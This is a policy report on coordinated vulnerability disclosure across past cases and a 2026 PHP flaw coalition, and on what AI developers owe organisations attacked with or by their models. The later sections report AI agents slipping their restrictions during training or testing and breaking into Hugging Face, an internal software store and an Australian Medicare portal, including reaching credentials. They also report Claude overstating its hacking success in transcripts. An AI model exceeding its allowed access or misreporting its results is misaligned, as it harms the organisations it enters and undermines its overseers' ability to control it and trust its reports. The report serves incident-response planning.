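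The US government contributed to the response. An FBI representative attended the meeting in Atlanta where the group took shape, and the government funded SRI, the research institute whose analysis of the worm was essential. Participants were still scathing about the government's role, and one overstated the case by describing it as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". US-CERT joined the mailing list only in mid-March, and most of those who discussed the subject said that the government received information but shared none. Some found their research copied word for word into classified briefings without credit. The missing credit was also a security risk, because an official who reads the same finding in two unattributed reports may believe that two teams have confirmed it.

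Participants agreed less on what the government should have done. Some wanted it to pay for staff and shared tools, while others feared that American leadership would politicise the talks with foreign registries. China's registry had quickly agreed to block its addresses, for instance, but sharing data between China and the United States caused conflict within the group. Everyone who raised the subject wanted stronger law enforcement, since the group could contain the worm but not arrest its author.

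The Conficker Working Group's worst failure was in cleaning up infected computers. At least five million were still infected when the Rendon Group finished its study in June 2010. Nobody had the authority to repair them, and the working group had contacted internet providers mostly through personal acquaintances. It also never decided when its work would end, although registries wanted to know how long they would have to keep blocking addresses.

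Participants in the Conficker response recommended a formal decision-making process, early rules on the use of shared data and two or three paid staff to check the daily work. A memorandum could include all of these without becoming a contract. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* lists trust and communication channels among the main lessons, and ICANN began to identify a security contact at every national registry. A memorandum should also cover what happens when two emergencies coincide. One participant thought that Zeus, another malicious program, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker". If AI makes serious attacks more frequent, the same few experts will more often have to choose which one to work on.

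### Heartbleed: uneven notice and a useful experiment

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let anyone on the internet read parts of a vulnerable server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues) reconstructed who learned of the flaw and when.

| Date in 2014 | Who learned of the flaw |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Google, which discovered it and patched its own servers |
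| 31 March | Cloudflare, which protects and delivers other companies' websites |
| 1 April | OpenSSL's maintainers, from Google |
| 2 April | Codenomicon, a security company that found it independently and told Finland's national team the next day |
| 4 April | Akamai, which also delivers websites for others |
| 6 April | Red Hat, Debian and a few other distributors |
| 7 April | Everyone else, including Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper |

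OpenSSL's maintainers, the only people who could fix the library for everyone, learned of the flaw 11 days after Google and a day after Cloudflare. No one coordinated the whole case. Google and the Finnish team were handling separate reports of the same flaw, and when the maintainers learned that two groups had found it, they decided to release the fix. Large distributors such as Ubuntu got no advance notice, which probably delayed the fix for their users. An agreement should require the finder to tell the maintainer first and make one coordinator responsible for the list of other recipients.

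All but five of the hundred most popular websites had patched the flaw within 24 hours. Durumeric and colleagues saw the first attempt to exploit it about 21 and a half hours after publication, and found no sign of earlier attempts in the traffic they had stored. They counted 5,948 attempts by the end of April, but two-thirds of these came from a single public service that tested websites for the flaw, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

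Progress among smaller sites stalled after about two weeks. The researchers then ran an experiment that is still useful for planning joint responses. On 24 April they scanned the internet and found 588,686 vulnerable machines. They set aside devices such as routers, which their owners often had no way to patch, and looked up contact addresses for the networks containing the rest. They found 4,648 contacts and removed two very large organisations that did not directly manage the machines.

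The researchers divided the contacts at random into two groups. Group A received an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to instructions. Group B received the same kind of email on 7 May and served as the control group until then. They rescanned the machines every eight hours and counted a contact as having begun to patch once at least one machine on its list was safe.

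| Time after the first emails | Group A, notified | Group B, not yet notified |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, notified contacts were 47 per cent more likely to have begun patching, a difference of 12.7 percentage points, or about one extra contact patching for every eight emailed. Group B caught up after receiving its own emails, and the share that had begun patching levelled off at around 57 per cent in both groups. This is strong evidence that the emails worked, because the contacts were assigned at random. But a hosting company with a thousand vulnerable machines counted as a success once it had repaired one, so the experiment cannot show how many machines the emails protected.

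All seventeen contacts who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed. They usually explained that they had overlooked the machines in question or did not control them. The email gave them a list of those machines, which a general warning cannot provide. In the first round, 258 of the 2,308 emails could not be delivered.

Heartbleed was also unusually famous, and less famous flaws may get a weaker response. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues noted in *Didn't You Hear Me?* that earlier notification campaigns had helped many operators but left the vast majority of systems unpatched. An agreement should therefore assign somebody to scan for vulnerable machines and write to their operators after a fix comes out. Whoever does this should expect to send more than one message.

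### Log4Shell: a public repair without a warning

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, the logging program that thousands of other programs contain. An attacker could take control of a computer by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, maintain Log4j. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately sent them a description of the flaw and a demonstration exploit.

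The Apache team decided against an embargo because so many organisations used Log4j that secrecy seemed impractical. It began reviewing fixes in public on 29 November and marked a test version on 6 December, but published no security notice. For ten days, anyone following the project could see the fix, but nobody had warned the organisations at risk. This timeline comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

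On 9 December BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted a warning on WeChat with a partly hidden picture of an exploit. The Alibaba engineer alerted Apache, which released the fix the next day, earlier than planned. The board suspected that BoundaryX had worked out the flaw from the test version but could not confirm it. Alibaba told China's industry ministry on 13 December, long after the 48-hour deadline in the country's 2021 reporting rule.

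One company saw a surge in scanning less than two hours after the Log4j flaw became public. Within five days Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second, though defenders often could not tell researchers from attackers. The only activity the Cyber Safety Review Board found from before disclosure was over two days from 1 December, and it looked like somebody testing the Alibaba engineer's exploit.

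Governments played a larger role than they had against Conficker. CISA published a warning on 10 December and, three days later, a list of affected products that Dutch officials and outside researchers helped to build. Companies in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership for sharing information about threats, shared 17 analyses with CISA days before publishing them. On 17 December, CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks.

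Defenders soon had too much advice to sort through, including social media posts, vendors' notices and government alerts, some of which contradicted earlier ones. Researchers kept finding flaws in Log4j, so Apache released four new versions between 10 and 28 December, and organisations that had just finished patching had to start again. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on the response, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

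Many organisations did not know where they used Log4j. In theory, a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program, can show this. The board asked groups representing users of such lists, and none reported having found vulnerable copies that way. The lists often lacked version numbers and described components inconsistently.

The board was surprised that it had not learned of any major attack through Log4j, including on critical infrastructure. It warned that nobody collects reports of such attacks in one place, so some may have gone unnoticed. It also suggested that open-source projects may need to issue warnings at the same time as fixes. An agreement should require this of projects that can't repair a flaw in private, and should name one place for the current list of affected products so that defenders don't have to compare twenty lists.

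### What became of the review board

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to investigate serious incidents and publish the lessons without assigning blame. Its model was the US agency that investigates air crashes. In the board's *Review of Inaugural Proceedings* (2023), its leaders called the Log4j inquiry "a successful proof of concept". They were judging their own work, but the inquiry produced a more complete account of the Log4j response than any participant had published.

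The board consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals about Log4j but could not compel anyone to answer. BoundaryX did not reply to its questions, and a Chinese embassy official gave a spoken statement but refused to answer follow-up questions. An American subpoena would probably not have helped in either case, though it could help an inquiry into an American AI developer.

The board completed two more reviews, one on the hacking group Lapsus$ and one on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members. Its memo cited eliminating "the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The dismissals ended the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign against US telephone companies.

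In a May 2025 letter, senators asked the department to re-establish the board (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted the department to review the board's structure first because it had no safeguard against conflicts of interest. His concern was reasonable, since company employees on the board could end up investigating competitors.

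The board was still empty in November 2026, and no other federal body had taken over its reviews, as Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reported. Members of Congress have proposed two successors:

- Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 would create an independent board of five members with the power to subpoena witnesses. It would investigate attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses. Markey objects that AI companies largely control the investigation of their own agents' break-ins, according to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*.
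- The ROOT CAUSE Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 17 November, would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA.

Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. A board inside CISA would also depend on an agency that has had no confirmed leader since January 2025, which *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) criticises. Parties to an agreement therefore can't count on the US government to establish what went wrong. They should promise to preserve their records and publish a joint timeline, and they should choose an outside reviewer before an incident gives any of them a reason to hide information.

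### How the four responses compare

| Case | Speed | Leaks and exposure | Reach to small operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | 99 days from the vendors' meeting to the fixes | Details public 13 days after the fixes | Some client products had no announced fix on release day |
| Conficker | 83 days from the worm's appearance to the group's announcement | Press reported part of the plan six days early; members feared the author was reading their emails | At least five million computers still infected in 2010 |
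| Heartbleed | 17 days from discovery to the fix; 6 after OpenSSL was told | Second finder after 12 days; news spread privately among large companies | 3% of HTTPS sites in the top million still vulnerable after almost two months |
| Log4Shell | 16 days from the report to the fix | Repair visible after 5 days, flaw public after 15 | No list of users; vulnerable copies likely to remain for a decade or longer |

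The speeds are hard to compare directly because the DNS group had to prepare fixes for many products, while Apache had to repair one. The DNS group was the slowest of the three that handled a newly found flaw, but it was the only one to get most vendors ready before the public knew about the flaw. It could take 99 days because few people were likely to find the flaw by accident. Taking that long would be much riskier now that AI makes rediscovery easier.

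All four groups did best when a few organisations could protect everyone else. The registries for eight address endings could cut off millions of computers infected with the older versions of Conficker, and a few vendors could repair most DNS servers. The groups did worst when thousands of operators each had to find and repair their own machines. Large companies usually had staff to do this and were more likely to have heard early, so early notice added to an advantage they already had.

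For Ferry's 4,000 users, the parties to a good agreement would therefore spend as much effort on the weeks after the release as on the embargo. A coordinator could scan the internet for Ferry's login page, including copies inside the medical archive, and email each operator the addresses of its vulnerable machines. The hospital might then learn from the email that it runs Ferry, rather than finding out through a break-in.

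## How did a coalition handle the critical PHP flaws of October 2026?

In October 2026, thousands of operators again had to find and patch their own machines, this time because of two flaws in the programming language PHP. PHP powers some 70 per cent of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). The flaws, together named PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server without a password. A coalition led by OpenAI worked on them in secret for two months. On 21 October, the day the fixes came out, OpenAI published a general process for handling such cases.

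### A known fault becomes an emergency

PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and contractors, as Daubois explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026). The team had known about part of the problem since 2024, when a developer fixing a fault found in an outside audit noticed the first signs of one of the flaws. It worked out several repairs, but each could break existing programs, give attackers a new way to knock servers offline or require changes to many third-party extensions. Members decided by consensus and could not agree on a repair. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit the flaw, so other work kept taking priority. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that pays some PHP developers, calls the delay "a structural failure" in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

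AI-assisted research showed how dangerous the fault was. The Foundation had enrolled PHP in Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme to help open-source projects find and fix flaws, and the security company Calif began an audit under it on 30 July. On 11 August Calif, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, reported that strangers could take over servers through the fault found in 2024. OpenAI reported the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, sent its own report only 13 days later, on 24 August, and OpenAI added further routes of attack on 18 September. Wiz's report is stronger evidence of independent rediscovery than the two reports of 11 August, because OpenAI financed Calif's audit and Calif used OpenAI's model.

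From 11 August, the Foundation's security staff put the repair ahead of everything else, eventually working weekends and around the clock. Ordinary reports kept arriving, and between 1 July and the release the security team published 15 other or related CVE entries and reviewed more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

According to OpenAI, PHP's maintainers led the repair and release, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped with research and coordination and prepared protections before publication. Zorz reports that the coalition also involved the White House's task force on AI, the Office of the National Cyber Director, CISA and international partners.

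The private work lasted 71 days from Calif's report, which would have fit within Google's 90-day limit but not within shorter ones. A 30-day limit would have expired on 10 September and CERT/CC's 45-day limit on 25 September, both well before the first known attempt to attack the flaws. A deadline might have forced the maintainers to choose a repair sooner. But they had failed to agree on one for two years, so a finder who enforced a strict deadline could easily have ended up publishing a critical flaw in most of the web without a fix.

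### The leak and the early release

The coalition was aiming for a 22 October release. On 20 October, the PHP Foundation found the flaws' CVE identifiers circulating online. Technical details also leaked before the release, according to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026), and PHP brought the release forward by a day.

Several companies used honeypots, decoy servers that log attacks, to record when outsiders began trying to exploit the flaws. The timeline below draws on GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and Amazon's findings, as described in Riley's *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (2026). The release time comes from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, as reported in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

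| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 October, 21:03 | PHP reserves two CVE identifiers |
| 17 October | Amazon's honeypots record the first known attempt |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The identifiers begin circulating online |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's honeypots receive their first related request |
| 21 October, 08:36 | GreyNoise sees a scanning tool with one identifier's number in its name |
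| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases fixes for four versions |
| 21 October, 13:48 | The first CVE entry becomes public |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities |
| 28 October, 05:14 | An attacker first takes over one of GreyNoise's test servers |

PHP therefore published its fixes less than 23 hours after the identifiers leaked. Four minutes later, WordPress published *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026), which urged owners of sites built on its publishing system to update. Others in the supply chain had to improvise. The volunteer Ondřej Surý prepared installable packages after PHP moved the date, so some users depended on one person being free that day. According to Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), warnings filled the news and social media while organisations worldwide rushed to respond.

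Commentators disagreed about how well this went. On release day, Krazit (2026) wrote in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the community had "stumbled across the finish line". Nine days later, Whittaker judged that the embargo had largely held and that coordinated disclosure had worked. The embargo did fail, but by then the maintainers had a fix almost ready.

### Attempted attacks and confirmed break-ins

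The largest numbers in the press counted attempts, most of which achieved nothing.

| Observer | Attempts | Confirmed break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 21 October | Thousands in the 10 hours before the announcement; millions by late that day | None known by 22 October |
| Wordfence, a firewall for WordPress sites, by 22 October | More than 74,000 attempts and probes blocked | None on more than 5 million sites |
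| GreyNoise, 21 to 28 October | 209,276 | Two, both on its own deliberately vulnerable servers |

By 26 October, attacks had also succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Somebody therefore had a working exploit, but no organisation lost anything in these attacks.

The most serious claim came two days later, when *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in four countries and enter a network linked to the US government. This is plausible, because a capable group could have built its own exploit by then, but it comes from a single news report. The report describes a small number of selected targets, which fits with the absence of mass break-ins.

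The flaws were hard to exploit, which probably explains most of that absence. In the second week Adrian Sanabria, a security commentator, wrote that the public exploits did not appear to work, while Calif and another security company, Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones and had not released them. GreyNoise's figures support this, since attackers needed a week to take over one of its unpatched servers. Madhavapeddy's test with the OCaml library, in which an AI model wrote an exploit in under a minute, evidently doesn't represent flaws of this kind.

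Irei asks in a postmortem whether the alarm was a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The low number of break-ins can't settle that, because operators couldn't have known on 20 October that most attackers would fail. Patching at once was sensible for any website open to the internet. An operator who couldn't patch for some hours had a harder choice, since taking the site offline would have shut out readers to prevent a break-in that might never have happened.

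### The five-stage process

OpenAI's process is for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz describes its stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its effects, and build and test a fix. They also use the most capable AI models to search for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as distributors, hosting companies and firewall makers, get early notice.
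3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and keep helping operators to install the fix.

Early access depends on an organisation's role in protecting others, the time it needs to prepare, and its ability to keep secrets. Comparable organisations should get equal treatment, and the maintainers make the final decision. Each recipient gets only the information its job requires, which may be a few traces to look for in network logs or a complete working exploit.

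These criteria are sensible but can conflict. The archive company in Ferry's case protects hundreds of customers and needs weeks to prepare a fix, yet it may have no secure channel for reports. OpenAI's process lets the maintainers decide such cases. They have the best claim to decide because they answer for the software, but three volunteers would know little about the archive company's security. Xen's rules are easier to apply because they include size thresholds and a public application process. A rejected applicant also has something definite to dispute, which matters when early notice is worth money.

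Two of the events that should make the responders reconsider the date occurred in October. There was an attack attempt on the 17th and a leak on the 20th, and the timetable changed only after the leak.

The first stage did not catch everything. Within days of the release, researchers identified a third flaw. The PHP Foundation said that it required "a very unlikely combination" of settings and left the fix to a routine release (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). This spared operators a second emergency, unlike users of Log4j in 2021. On 19 November PHP fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an earlier PHP2Shell fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, Arghire described another flaw that reopened the same route into servers (2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives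 PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). If AI models had searched the original fix for gaps, as the first stage requires, they had missed at least one.

### Did early notice cause the leak?

The leaked identifiers almost certainly came from someone with inside knowledge, because a researcher who finds a flaw independently doesn't learn which identifiers PHP has reserved for it. That person must have revealed them, deliberately or carelessly, or had them stolen. The person need not have worked for an organisation on the early-notice list, because PHP's own team had the identifiers too.

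Early notice is still the most likely explanation for the leak, since it greatly increased the number of people who could make a mistake. The timing also fits, because the process notifies most recipients last, and the leak came eight days after PHP reserved the identifiers and two days before the planned release. Notifying most recipients late limits the damage, however, because defenders lose days instead of weeks if a leak happens at that point.

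CJ Moses, an Amazon security chief, said it was unclear how the attacker behind the 17 October attempt had obtained information about the exploit. More probes followed in the hours before the release, and they differed enough for Amazon to suspect more than one attacker. Whittaker considers both theft and independent discovery possible. Wiz had found the flaws in August without the coalition's help, so another group could have done the same by October, and early notice may have had nothing to do with the attempt. No one knows whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.

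### Who had protection in time?

Organisations close to the coalition were in the best position. The coalition planned to get fixes to the companies with the most servers before the public release, and Cloudflare and other security companies could filter attacks aimed at customers who had not patched. Whittaker thinks this probably prevented many break-ins. The first week's results can't confirm it, because most unprotected servers survived as well. The benefit would have come later, once attackers had working exploits and the large hosts had already patched.

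Makers of other products were less prepared. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that on 22 October companies were still checking whether their products contained the flaws, and that Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Red Hat were among those that had published advisories. PHP runs the control pages of many routers, storage devices and other appliances. Their owners can't install PHP's fix themselves and have to wait for the manufacturer, just as the hospital has to wait for the archive company. If Corvin's report about firewalls is correct, the first real victims were also owners of such appliances.

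The official release fixed only the four newest PHP series, although OffSeq lists every version since 5.4 as affected. Developers had adapted the fix to three older series, but users had to build it themselves. Arghire noted in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) that many servers run outdated versions. Early notice to a hosting company does little for a customer whose website works only with one of those versions.

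Amazon took a stricter view of timing, arguing that organisations should now patch critical flaws on internet-facing machines within hours, rather than the seven or 30 days many allow. It also wants investigators to search their logs back to at least 17 October, which is good advice for anyone who patched on release day and assumed that was enough. A limit of hours suits a cloud company with automatic updates, but a hospital waiting for a manufacturer's fix can't meet it and needs instructions for blocking access to the device in the meantime.

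### What a signed agreement would have changed

A signed confidentiality agreement would probably not have prevented the leak. Microsoft's partners sign such agreements, and at least one broke its agreement. It would have been better to give most recipients a private case name and withhold the CVE identifiers until shortly before the release. Vendors need the identifiers for their advisories, but they can add them in the last hour.

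An agreement could have made more difference on 17 October. If members that run honeypots had promised to check them daily for attempts to exploit the flaw, and to report any match to the coordinator within hours, the coalition might have learned of the attempt the same day. It could then have released the fix up to four days earlier, provided the fix was ready. Amazon announced its finding only after the release. Members would need to be told what an attack looks like, which is among the most sensitive information in the case, but a handful of companies with large honeypot networks would be enough.

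The parties could also have prepared an emergency release in advance by building the packages, drafting the notices and authorising one person to decide, which might have cut the time from 23 hours to six. Surý could have had a deputy. The agreement should also keep the group together after the first rush of patching, because the incomplete fix came to light 29 days after the release.

None of this would have resolved the disagreement within PHP's security team that delayed the repair from 2024. Funding would have helped more. The Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the flaws full-time. Whittaker reports that the number of contributors has stayed about the same while bug reports have increased, and criticises large technology companies for not paying their share. An agreement could require companies that benefit from early notice to fund the maintainers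 who provide it, as long as payment doesn't buy a place on the list.

A joint response agreement should also settle who leads. OpenAI financed the audit, reported the flaw, led the coalition and wrote the process that others may now adopt. It gave resources to a project that badly needed them, but it also sells the models that found the flaw and has an interest in how the events are presented. The maintainers' final say is a partial safeguard. An independent coordinator would be a stronger one, especially if two AI developers report the same flaw and want different disclosure dates.

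### The questions OpenAI left open

OpenAI asked maintainers, researchers and operators for help working out how long embargoes should last, how to balance wide early notice against the risk of leaks, and how to repair old versions that no longer receive security updates. Capacity may prove just as difficult, because the PHP flaws occupied the coalition for two months and the same hosting companies, firewall makers and government teams would have to prepare for each new case. OpenAI said it had already found several other significant flaws and expected such findings to "increase sharply in the coming months".

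The most contentious question is whether governments or operators may use a flaw to patch systems they own or are authorized to manage but can no longer log in to. A hospital, for example, might have a forgotten server whose administrator left years ago. Using the flaw could be the quickest way to repair it, and the owner would have agreed. But the attempt could crash the server and would look like an attack in the logs. This approach also requires a working exploit, which Calif and Trail of Bits had good reason not to share. An owner with physical access to the machine should usually disconnect it instead.

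OpenAI also outlined a permanent system that would scan the whole internet and either alert the owners of vulnerable sites or patch the sites itself. There is good evidence for scanning and alerting, since individual emails made operators more likely to begin patching in the Heartbleed experiment. Automatic patching is much riskier. PHP's maintainers worried for two years that their fix would break existing programs, and the version they released turned out to be incomplete. A system that patched every site in October would have had to patch them all again in November, and the owners of any sites it broke might not have known the cause.

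## What must an AI developer do for organisations attacked with or by its models?

On 11 August 2026, the day OpenAI first reported one of the PHP flaws to the language's maintainers, it also discovered that one of its own agents had broken into an Australian government website in June. It told the Australians 30 days later, according to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026). Different staff probably handled the two cases, but OpenAI also had decades of other people's practice to follow when reporting a flaw, and almost none for responding after its own software had exploited one to attack somebody.

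### What a developer can see and do

Incident response used to involve the victim, its suppliers, outside investigators and the police. The AI developer is a new party because, if it hosts the model, every request from the attacker and every answer from the model passes through its servers. It can therefore do several things that the others can't:

- It can read the requests and answers, which may name the target, the flaw and any stolen passwords.
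- It can close the attacker's accounts and look for others with the same payment details or internet addresses.
- It can adjust the model's safeguards so that other customers can't easily repeat the method.
- It can find further targets in the transcripts and warn them, perhaps before the attacker reaches them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists how the company monitors released models, including through classifiers (here, programs that flag suspicious requests), other automated detection, human review and investigations.

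A developer is limited in what it can do. Under some business contracts, it stores none of the customer's requests. If an attacker is using a stolen account, closing it also cuts off an innocent customer.

None of these measures works if attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, because the developer has no logs to search and no account to close. Attackers can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further. If they instead pay a hosting company to run the model, that company can do much of what a developer would, so an agreement should cover hosting companies too.

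Open-weight models also limit what a ban achieves, because a banned attacker can switch to one and continue the attack where the developer can no longer see it. The ban may interrupt the attack for only a few hours, so the developer should warn the known targets when it imposes the ban.

Victims can run an open-source model themselves, so they don't have to send their logs to an AI company that may turn out to be the source of the attack. Hugging Face used one such model, GLM 5.2, to investigate its July break-in, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

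### When outsiders misuse a model

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it judged this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after the first signs. The report could wait that long because Anthropic had already sent its notices to victims.

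Security researchers criticised the report for giving hardly any indicators of compromise. Readers learned how the campaign worked but got no useful list of addresses to look for in their own logs. The omission is partly defensible because the attackers mostly used common hacking tools that leave few distinctive traces. But even two-month-old addresses would have let other organisations search their September logs, so Anthropic should have published any it had, or at least given them to national response teams.

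The campaign also showed that a developer's transcripts can be misleading, because Claude sometimes exaggerated its success and claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A developer that relied on the transcripts alone could have told an organisation that it had lost data when it hadn't. Comparing the transcripts with the victim's logs can correct such errors.

### Hugging Face: a victim finds the intruder first

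In the two main cases of 2026 in which a developer's own agents were the intruders, the developer was OpenAI. Its models got past their restrictions during training or testing and entered other organisations' systems to get what they needed for their tasks.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked because the attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes this account from a talk OpenAI gave in August.

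OpenAI later said it had disclosed the break-in the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It was presumably counting from that exchange, since Hugging Face had published its own report five days before OpenAI's announcement. Almost any response will look fast if the developer starts counting only when it is certain of its own role.

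OpenAI also had an earlier reason to look for victims. On 4 July, its agents caused an outage by overloading Artifactory, the internal software store they had broken into. OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials and repaired the flaw. Its technical report places the outage before the Hugging Face intrusion, so a thorough check of what the agents had reached outside the company might have exposed the danger in time. OpenAI has since promised to centralise its incident response.

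### The Australian Medicare portal: 83 days to a notice

The agent in the Australian case was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions when it entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia. The timeline below comes from documents tabled in parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and from the *Guardian*'s reporting, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises. Dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

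| Date | Days since entry | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in by this date |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | 84 | The agency's security staff begin to deal with the email |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency |
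| 19 September | 92 | The Prime Minister's office learns of the break-in |
| 22 September | 95 | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | 97 | The Prime Minister makes the break-in public |

Most accounts give the delay as 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. They combine an American date for the break-in with an Australian date for the email.

Nearly two-thirds of the delay came before OpenAI noticed anything. Even if it had emailed the agency within a day of recording the break-in, the agency would have heard on day 55 instead of day 83, still almost eight weeks late. OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face incident led it to review old training and test runs. A deadline for notices therefore has to come with a duty to monitor agents while they work.

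OpenAI chose to wait the other 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. It has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, also quotes Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, who said his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Orr had no such delay to defend, as Anthropic had found no break-ins of its own at Australian government websites, but Anthropic can now be expected to meet the standard he described.

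### A break-in reported as a flaw

OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. This fits the company's policy for flaws in other people's software, under which it prefers to write to a vendor's security mailbox. *Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the email at length. In it, OpenAI first notifies the agency of "a security vulnerability" and then explains that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read files and create a small test file on the server.

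Agency staff therefore handled the message as an ordinary flaw report. They read it in their daily check of the inbox, nearly 36 hours after it arrived, and spent the following days finding out whether the flaw was real. That would have been a respectable start on an ordinary report, but it was far too slow for a break-in. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security operations centre, but its analysts took up the case only on the night of 14 September. A telephone call to the centre could have saved more than four days.

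White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon told the inquiry staff had seen "a technical situation" and looked for technical counterparts. Kwon thought in retrospect that they should have gone directly to government officials. But staff should have contacted both, because officials can't examine a server. Stone is harsher and points out that OpenAI had about 75 staff in Australia and a lobbying firm that knew how to reach ministers' offices. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the email arrived. Marles didn't know what Altman knew at the time, and the news may not have reached OpenAI's own leaders.

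The agency is partly to blame. OpenAI offered in the email to brief the agency's security team and supply evidence, but the agency took 12 days to ask for details.

OpenAI also wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its public statement of 28 September, however, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. OpenAI may have discovered this after sending the email, but an agency that trusted the email had less reason to change its passwords. Early notices will often be wrong in this way, so the developer should list what it hasn't checked yet, and the victim should replace any credentials the model could have reached.

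Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). After OpenAI apologised, he said the company had been constructive and open with the government since the breach became public (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026).

### More than 100 notices

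By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents, and it expected to notify more. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the review behind these notices covers about 50 petabytes of records and uses roughly 7,000 graphics processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. AI systems pick out possible cases, and human investigators examine the evidence. OpenAI had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion.

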